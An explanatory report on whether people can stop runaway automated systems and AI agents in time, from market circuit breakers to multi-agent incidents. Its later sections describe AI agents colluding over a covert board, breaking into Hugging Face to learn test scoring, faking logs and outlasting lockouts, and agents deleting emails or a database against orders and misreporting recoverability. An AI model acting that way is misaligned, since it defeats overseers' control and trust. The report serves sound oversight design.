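Individual shares had no comparable pause, and their worst minutes came just as the E-Mini began to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could decide whether to continue. Staff had to work out whether the price data were wrong, whether exchanges might later cancel trades, and how much more risk the firm could take.

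This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it left few buyers in the market while everyone was deciding. The only prices available for some automatic orders were placeholders, which firms had posted because a rule required them to always quote a price. A few shares in large companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. Prices were mostly back to normal by 3 p.m. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

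Each firm took the safe option for itself and made the crisis worse for everyone else, as the Spanish generators did when they disconnected to protect themselves. Calling in people therefore did harm, even though those people probably judged well. The exchanges could repair some of the harm afterwards because they had the authority to cancel trades between other parties, but nobody had similar authority over the two booksellers.

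### Whose fault was it?

The fund company, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had disrupted the market. It said in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that the E-Mini had risen during its sale and that the gap between buying and selling prices had widened for less than a second. Its 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day.

The company's share of the whole day's trading is misleading, though. In the crucial 13 minutes before 2:45, its program sold about 35,000 contracts, roughly 44% of the net total of about 80,000 sold by all investors who were reducing their holdings. The rise that the company mentioned came mostly after the pause, when the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

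Other people probably contributed to the fall. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home near London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing. However, he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* says regulators initially suspected that this had made things worse, but the regulators' final findings did not treat it as a main cause. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton said that no single factor was responsible and called for "deep breath mechanisms" to give markets time to recover.

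The pause worked within seconds because the exchange's software only had to detect that the price was about to fall too far, not settle the dispute, which took years.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, people at Knight Capital had to find the cause of the damage before they could stop it. The brokerage handled about a tenth of US share trading. Its order router split large orders into smaller ones. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send out ten orders for 100 each, count the shares it had bought and stop at 1,000.

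Knight had just installed new software on its router's servers, but a technician had missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The missed server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that code on. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted the shares without testing the old code again. So when orders reached the missed server, it sent out smaller orders without stopping.

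The first signs of trouble were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to Knight's staff between about 8:01 a.m. and 9:30, when the market opened and the damage began. The e-mails named the router and the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not review them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

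After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Staff had to watch the main risk screen because it gave no automatic alerts. The screen also did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account held trades from several sources, which made it harder to tell where the new ones were coming from.

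Technical staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers run the old code too. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the staff made the problem worse by acting on a wrong diagnosis. Their fix would have been sensible if the new software had been the cause.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades, leaving Knight with net purchases of $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of $3.15 billion in others. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute it took to stop the orders.

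A simple automatic stop would have been far faster. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. Even a limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have stopped the orders in about 41 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

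Knight's staff could presumably have disconnected the router by hand, but they had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers, so hesitation is understandable while the cause is unknown. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With that guidance, staff could have stopped the router first and looked for the cause afterwards.

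### The trader who caught his own error

A trader at Citigroup in London more quickly stopped a runaway order that he or she had started. On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. Each unit of the index was worth about $7,700, so the system created an order for $444 billion.

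The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the times.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | The trader dismisses the warnings, and the order goes to a trading program |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | A monitoring desk receives 284 alerts |
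| 09:07 | The trader notices that the firm's position is wrong |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 09:31 | Another monitoring team e-mails the first one |

The 711 warnings appeared in a single list, with only 18 visible at a time. Reading them at five seconds each would have taken almost an hour. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which stop an order whatever the trader does. The other 646 were soft blocks, and one click overrode them all, even if the trader had not scrolled down.

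The most important warning should have shown that the whole order was far too large, but a data feed was down, so it displayed a message that the total could not be found. The missing feed also made the system use a price of −1 instead of about $7,700. The trader checked the order's value, saw −58,000,000 and took it for the intended sale. A final confirmation box showed a total of about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

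Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the original $444 billion order. Hard blocks cancelled $248 billion before it left the first system, another $7 billion failed to enter the trading program, and the program suspended orders worth $163 billion after they had begun to trade.

People also had time to act because the trading program was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. In nearly 14 minutes, it sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the amount it had been given to sell. Even so, a broad European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

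The trader noticed the mistake because the firm's position should have been positive $1.075 billion but was negative $800 million. The monitoring desk, which was covering for a team on leave, saw the market fall. It called other desks and checked the news for the cause, but did not at first connect the fall with a Citigroup order. The other team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. When no one answered that team's e-mail, the team waited four hours to follow up.

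Unlike the monitors, the trader had a definite expectation to compare with the numbers on the screen. The overseer of a group of AI agents may have no such expectation, especially if the agents chose the trades themselves.

One more hard block would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on the total value of an order, which stood at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. London instead capped each stock in the order at $2 billion, so an order with 349 stocks could have passed that check at almost $700 billion. Limits on each AI agent can leave the same gap if nobody limits the group as a whole.

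### Which controls need a person?

Markets now use several controls against runaway trading. A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity that crosses a preset limit. A kill switch stops a system outright, and a person usually operates it.

| Control | What triggers it | What it does | Does a person have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard order limit | An order or a firm's total exceeds a set size | Rejects the order | No |
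| Soft order limit | An order exceeds a lower size | Shows a warning | Yes |
| Price band | A share's price reaches the edge of a range around its recent average | Blocks trades outside the range, then pauses trading in the share | No |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Halts all US share trading | No |
| Kill switch | Usually a decision by staff | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones | Usually |

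Order limits are the earliest safeguard because they apply before an order reaches the market. A 2010 SEC rule requires US brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits or look like duplicates. The SEC found that Knight Capital had violated this rule.

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges first tried a circuit breaker that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Bad trades could still happen before the pause began. From 2013, exchanges replaced this rule with price bands, which prevent trades at extreme prices.

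Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes and their price band is 5%, so nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes, which is long enough for people to check the news and make a phone call.

A price band would have blocked the booksellers' spiral in the first round, because prices rose 27% at a time, but it can miss a slower one. A price that rises steadily by 1% a minute stays only about 2.5% above its average for the past five minutes, so it never reaches the edge of the band, yet it doubles in 70 minutes. People have time to notice a rise like that if somebody compares the current price with the price an hour earlier.

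Market-wide circuit breakers give people more time. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes unless it comes near the end of the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. In 2010, the breakers required a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Flash Crash didn't trigger them because the drop was just short of that.

With a kill switch, a person can stop a program that fails in a way nobody wrote a rule for, but the switch is only as fast as the person who uses it. It also can't undo trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have held whatever the router had bought by then, and would have had to sell those shares in a moving market.

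Automatic controls still depend on people to set the limits. Citigroup's trading program suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 15%. The firm had raised that limit from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic was making prices swing, and didn't review it again until after the error two years later. The FCA says the old limit would have suspended more of the order.

### Almost 1,300 halts in one day

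On August 24, 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in China. The S&P 500 fell by about 5%, too little to halt the whole market, but price bands halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. The halts affected 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds.

Such a fund holds a collection of shares and itself trades like a share. Dealers normally keep its price close to the value of its holdings. If a fund with $100 of shares trades at $98, a dealer can buy the fund, sell the shares it holds and keep the $2 difference. But if some of those shares are halted or haven't opened yet, the dealer can't sell them and isn't sure what they are worth. So dealers stopped buying, fund prices fell further, and the funds hit their own price bands. About one fund in five fell by at least 20% at some point that day, compared with about one individual stock in twenty.

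The bands also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $100 reopens at $75 with a 10% band, as many funds had just after the market opened. It can rise only to $82.50 before another halt. If it reopens at the edge of the band each time, it takes three halts, totaling 15 minutes, to get back to about $99.80. Exchanges have since changed how halted shares reopen.

The halts still prevented trades at the absurd prices seen in 2010, so they may have done more good than harm. But halting one part of a connected market can stop traders from keeping prices consistent in the other parts. Halting the whole market avoids that problem but also stops trading that was working properly. Human reviewers could not have made up for the weak rules that morning, because hardly any team could have reviewed so many halts one by one.

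### Do traders rush to trade before a halt?

A circuit breaker might also help cause the fall that triggers it. If trading halts when the market is down 7%, and it is already down 6.5%, anyone who needs to sell that day has a reason to sell before the halt. If enough people do this, the market falls to the 7% limit. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 theoretical model how it could arise.

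In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later, shares fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed after the halt, the fall reached 7% in a minute or two. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

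On October 27, 1997, the Dow fell 350 points and trading in New York stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow took less than 25 minutes to reach the next limit, a total fall of 550 points, and the market closed early. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found signs that people had hurried to trade before the second halt.

These cases are hard to interpret because prices near a limit have usually fallen for a reason and might have kept falling without the limit. A better test compares markets with different limits. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) compared trading in Nikkei index futures in Osaka, which had strict price limits, and Singapore, which had looser ones. They found no sign that Osaka's limits attracted prices. Instead, trading moved to Singapore when prices came close to Osaka's limits.

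The US trading halts of March 2020 are also evidence against a strong magnet effect. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index never reached the next limit, 13%, although it ended one of those days down 12%. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. However, the group was judging a system that its own members ran, and four halts are a small sample.

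The gap between limits may explain part of the difference. After China's first halt, prices had to fall another two percentage points to close the market for the day, whereas after the first US halt they had to fall another six to trigger a second 15-minute pause. Sellers in China therefore had much more reason to hurry. The evidence supports setting the limit for a full stop well beyond the limit for a short pause, but it doesn't support abandoning pauses.

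### AI agents on trading desks

The programs in these cases followed fixed rules, even if their owners had misunderstood them. The Bank of England is now considering what happens when AI agents make the trading decisions. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms had so far mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

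Breeden warned that agents could make price swings worse in a crisis if they respond to the same triggers in similar ways. She thought relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic. She asked, without proposing a rule, whether markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. The Bank and the FCA are working with a consortium of experts from finance, technology companies and universities to explore how to govern such agents.

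Her colleagues have raised the same concerns. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 about "deep trading agents" that people might not fully understand (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025, he told members of Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

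These statements are consistent if the danger depends on how much firms let agents do. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Agents with conditional autonomy were reported by 22%, and agents with broad autonomy by only 2%. The figures cover financial firms in general, so they don't show how many agents trade.

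The committee also warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended. The Flash Crash offers some support for this prediction, because most of the programs involved were doing what their owners had set them to do.

The Bank is testing part of this in simulations. In April it told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the tests would focus on herding, in which agents copy each other or make the same choice at once (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Breeden said Germany's central bank is also involved and the work could explore safeguards as well as the causes of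 herding.

A useful experiment would run the same simulated crisis with and without a halt, and vary how many agents share a model. The pause in 2010 worked because some traders thought prices had fallen too far and were willing to buy. If nearly all the agents judge a crisis the same way, sell orders may just pile up during the pause. The experiment could also show whether agents that know the limit rush to sell before prices reach it, which is called a magnet effect. But simulated agents don't risk real money, and their behaviour may depend heavily on the researchers' instructions.

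A kill switch that stops only faulty agents would also require the authorities to know which orders come from them. Business Quarter reports that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. If nobody can identify the faulty agents' orders in time, the authorities can only stop all AI agents or the whole market. Stopping all the agents would also remove those still buying, much as firms removed buyers when they paused their own trading on May 6, 2010.

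## Do AI agents call for help in time, and can people then understand and stop them?

At Knight Capital and Citigroup, software produced warnings that people overlooked or dismissed. An AI agent can go further and ask a person a question before it acts, as Waymo's cars do when they are unsure. That question could be the earliest warning people get.

### When an agent should ask

The basic deferral rule is that an agent should ask for help when it can expect acting alone to cost more than asking. Let p be the chance that its next step is a mistake, L the loss from that mistake and q the chance that a person would catch it. Interrupting the person costs c, and each of the T seconds of waiting costs w. The agent should ask if

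pqL > c + wT

Suppose an agent is about to place a $5,000 order that has a 4% chance of being worthless. A perfect reviewer would save $200 on average, so the agent should ask if the interruption costs $20 and a one-minute wait costs another $60. But if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, asking saves about $27 on average, which is less than the $80 it costs. Even with a perfect reviewer, asking isn't worthwhile if each second of waiting costs $5, because a one-minute wait then costs $300. Agents that follow this rule will therefore ask less often as the pace rises.

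The rule can catch a mistake in the agent's own step, but a runaway loop may not contain one. In the booksellers' price spiral, both programs applied their owners' rules correctly, so p was close to zero in every round. Unlike a simple pricing program, an agent built on a language model might recognise that a price of $1 million is absurd. But a price that starts at $100 takes 39 rounds to reach $1 million, and at one round a second it peaks only 13 seconds later.

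In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes an experiment with a similar problem. Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same code and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some even used self-replicating malware for sabotage. Each agent was pursuing a clear task, so it was unlikely to call for help out of uncertainty about what to do.

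An agent may also count only its own owner's losses. Suppose 100 companies' agents are in a loop with a 1% chance of doing $100,000 of damage, spread evenly among the companies. A single company that bore all the damage would expect to lose $1,000, far more than the $80 it costs to ask. With the damage spread out, each company expects to lose only $10, so none of the agents asks. In San Francisco, the same problem led cars to ask too often, because none of them accounted for the queue it was adding to.

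### Teams in which nobody checks

Agents can also fail to call for help because none of them looks for a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. In the main test, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the basic team, a manager agent split the work among eight programmer agents, which could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

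The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between missing sick patients and overspending. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would raise the average cost to at least $1,445, while the budget allowed treatment for only 14 patients.

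With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and check whether any agent had run the finished software on real data, seen it fail sick patients and tried to fix it. In the basic teams, at least one agent saw such a failure in only about 27% of runs. In the rest, no agent had seen a failure it could have reported. Agents that did see one were less likely to fix it than an agent working alone, and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it.

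The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. The table shows average results across the five models.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team in the share of cases caught | Part of the gain explained by testing, finding and fixing failures |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
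| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole system, and was allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and it seems to have made the programmers more cautious without making them test more. Only the safety lead and the document together worked reliably across models. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

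Requiring any programmer with a safety concern to escalate it to the manager did not close the gap either. A duty to report does little if nobody runs the software and sees it fail. The safety lead, much like an overseer, had both a duty to look for failures and the power to act on them.

Diffusion of responsibility accounted for much less of the difference in a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender and had to limit misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 with the other models, but testing, finding and fixing failures accounted for only about 16% of the difference. In both this task and the sepsis task, the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the percentages don't prove that the behaviours caused the difference. The researchers also tested only Anthropic's models, and escalations went to an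 AI manager, so the study doesn't measure how often agents would call a person.

The results fit an earlier study of 12 tasks by some of the same researchers. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically.

### Twelve hundred agents and no call to a person

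In July 2026, a large group of agents had good reason to alert a person, and none did. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of them impossible. It intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server. About 1,200 agents did so, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

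*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a search of about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. They found between three and six such agents, none of which alerted anyone. One reasoned that reporting was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anybody and didn't look for one.

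Many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task, so a lack of warning signs doesn't explain the silence. When they had doubts, they sometimes consulted other agents, which had no authority to decide. One agent considered emailing the owner of a dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

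Anderson saw no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. He suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually willing to join in. However, OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part and that a few acted to stop a transfer of private data, but none of these agents told a person.

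The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that restoring the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer. The case is therefore no guide to how often agents call for help in general, but it does show that they can recognise a problem, discuss it at length and still not call anyone. OpenAI says it is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

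### No single log explains what happened

Each agent works from its own context, the text available to its model at that moment. Other agents get its messages and files, but usually not the reasoning behind them. The explanation for what a group does is therefore spread over many logs, and an overseer who opens one sees only a small part of it.

The July message board shows how little a single message can reveal. The first post asked for an idea and included the words "no consumer". The agent meant that the software flaw it had to use in its test led nowhere, which it had concluded after hours of work. A person who read only the message could hardly have guessed that. The agent also misunderstood why others then began to post. It concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without recognising that its own message had inspired them. Even an honest explanation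 from this agent would therefore have misled an overseer.

Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents can gradually change until people can no longer read it, and that oversight can be overloaded faster than people can intervene. In July, the agents developed their own abbreviations, reply codes and mailboxes within days. They also exchanged thousands of files, most of them compressed and split into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

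There was too much text for a person to read anyway. Besides the files, the board held about 63,000 messages, which would take 175 hours to read at ten seconds each. Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes). Even if each contained only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 34 working years to read them all.

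Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing over six days. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis that was also hard to follow. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, did this analysis, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

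Some of the logs were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents had faked a command or its result. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find. An overseer who relies on a log in a crisis needs to know whether the agents can change it.

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, the target of the attack, had to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events that the attackers left. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and reconstructed the events in hours instead of days.

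That is fast for an investigation, but a loop limited to minutes would end before the analysis was ready. Hugging Face also still did not know which model was behind the attack when it disclosed the incident on July 16. Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira later said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

Checking each agent separately is faster, but it can miss what the agents do together. Anderson cites a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that these tasks were parts of an attack.

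### Telling an agent to stop

People may understand a problem at once and still be unable to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an agent look through her email. The agent ran on a computer in her home, using the open-source program OpenClaw. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one it started deleting messages without asking.

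Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and a screenshot of her conversation with the agent. At 6:00 p.m., she asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it once not to do that and twice to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, TechBriefly (2026) reports.

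Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do within about a minute of her first question. Her first attempts to stop the agent failed because she sent her orders to the agent itself, which carried on. Killing the processes worked because it did not require the agent to cooperate. A reliable kill switch has to act on the software that runs the agent. Yue also needed to be near the computer running the agent, and someone overseeing 40 agents on rented servers could not get to all of those machines in person.

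Yue's instruction to wait for her approval had failed before she arrived. She explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens older parts of a conversation to make room for new text. The instruction was lost because it was only a sentence in that conversation. If the software itself had blocked deletions until she approved them, compaction would not have removed the block.

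In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission, and he found out only after the deletion was complete. The agent told him that he could not restore the data. He would have given up if he had believed it, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Being able to reverse the damage mattered more than how quickly he responded.

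Both cases involved one agent with one owner, so neither person had to work out which of several agents had caused the problem, or whether stopping one would make another behave worse. These cases were easier than a crisis among interacting agents, but one person still needed several attempts and the other was too late.

### Eleven days in July

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case so far of people intervening in a crisis involving many AI agents. Wijk et al. and OpenAI give the main dates, with approximate times in UTC.

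| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| July 5 to 8 | After an outage, security staff rebuild the server, which also wipes the board |
| July 8, 23:00 | An agent starts a new board |
| July 11, 04:40 | An agent finds a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 11, 16:00 | An agent gains the ability to run commands there |
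| July 12, 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same time |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |

People had plenty of time. OpenAI decided to stop the tests about seven weeks after the first signs and more than ten days after the new board started. The agents worked at machine speed, but the attack as a whole took days because they had to experiment and wait for results.

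Escalation failed mainly because the staff who saw the early signs in May did not make clear to the leaders who handled the July outage how significant those signs were. The leaders treated the outage as a security problem with one server. Rebuilding the server happened to remove the agents' means of communication, but nobody changed the conditions that had led the agents to create it, and they soon had a new one.

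OpenAI had automatic monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

It is also unclear how much of the attack people stopped. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12, almost 21 hours after the initial break-in. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but could not identify it. There is no evidence that a person meant to end the attack then. Hugging Face's staff did intervene the next day, when they cut off the remaining agents' access.

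Those agents kept running after they were locked out. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not switch off OpenAI's agents. One agent took an error message to mean the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Others turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers, on July 19.

OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know that they were the attackers. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked for help revoking some stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

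Both companies have since tried to shorten the delay. Attackers had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI expects its responders to pause the activity that triggered an alert of the highest severity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Unlike the half-hour rule for nuclear plants, OpenAI's rule can leave the agents running while a person decides. In July, its 30-minute deadline would have been soon enough if an alert had come when the agents found their first way in, because they needed another 11 hours before they could run commands on Hugging Face's servers. But agents in a loop with one-second rounds would complete 1,800 rounds before the deadline.

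## What can be arranged in advance so that the person is not too late?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets the agents keep running while a person investigates. Alternatively, software can pause the agents as soon as they cross a preset limit, and a person then decides whether they may continue. Stock exchanges do much the same when they halt trading.

If the software pauses first, only detection and the automatic stop have to fit into the time budget. The person can take ten minutes or an hour to understand the problem. The pause still does some harm, but usually far less than runaway agents would do in the same time.

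The agents need a safe state to wait in. Purchasing agents might stop placing orders while other software keeps the records and receives suppliers' messages. Shutting everything down could leave the company with half-finished orders and no list of them. The software that runs the agents also has to enforce the pause, because an agent can lose or ignore an instruction, as Summer Yue found when hers kept deleting her email.

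### A spending limit for purchasing agents

Suppose a company has 20 agents that buy supplies around the clock. Together they normally spend $1,000 an hour, and no order exceeds $500. The company is willing to lose at most $50,000 in one incident. If its agents get into a loop with suppliers' agents, they could spend $100 a second, and the company assumes it would lose all of this money.

The company also needs to know how long a person takes to get control, so it runs 20 unannounced drills. The slowest overseer needs 10 minutes. The company can't treat that as a maximum, because if the next real call is like the drills, it has a 1 in 21 chance of taking longer.

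With only an alarm, the agents would keep spending during the handover:

$100 × 600 seconds = $60,000

This loss is more than the company can tolerate, even if the alarm sounds at the first bad order, so the limit has to stop the agents without waiting for a person. The same is true whenever the loss rate multiplied by the handover time exceeds the maximum tolerable loss, which here means any rate above about $83 a second.

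The limit must also leave room for losses after it trips. The software takes 2 seconds to stop the agents, which costs $200. Each agent may have one order on its way that nobody can recall, for a total of $10,000. Late deliveries cost $100 for each minute that the agents are paused, or $1,000 in 10 minutes. So

spending limit = $50,000 − $200 − $10,000 − $1,000 = $38,800

A slow overseer still costs money, but each extra minute now costs $100 instead of $6,000.

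The limit applies to everything the agents have spent since a person last reviewed their orders. A normal day's orders come to $24,000, so if someone reviews them every morning, ordinary business should not reach the limit. But if total spending grew by the booksellers' factor of 1.2684 every second, it would be 1.61 times as large by the time the stop took effect. The limit would then have to be about $24,200, barely more than a normal day's orders.

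A second limit, on the rate of spending, can stop the agents much sooner. If they spend $100 a second, a limit of $5,000 in any hour stops them within 50 seconds, and the company loses at most $16,200, including the costs after the stop. This limit would not stop agents that waste $4,000 an hour, but they would reach the $38,800 limit in less than ten hours.

Both limits have to apply to the group as a whole. If each of the 20 agents had its own limit of $38,800, together they could spend $776,000 without exceeding any limit. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast agents act, how much they consume in total and how often they use each tool, both for single agents and for groups. They admit that the thresholds are difficult to choose.

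They also suggest clearance periods, during which either party can cancel a deal. If the company's suppliers allowed 15 minutes, an overseer who stepped in 10 minutes after the hourly limit tripped could cancel every bad order, because the oldest would be about 11 minutes old. A clearance period longer than the handover time makes most of the damage reversible, though suppliers may charge more for it.

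### Stopping the agents that other agents started

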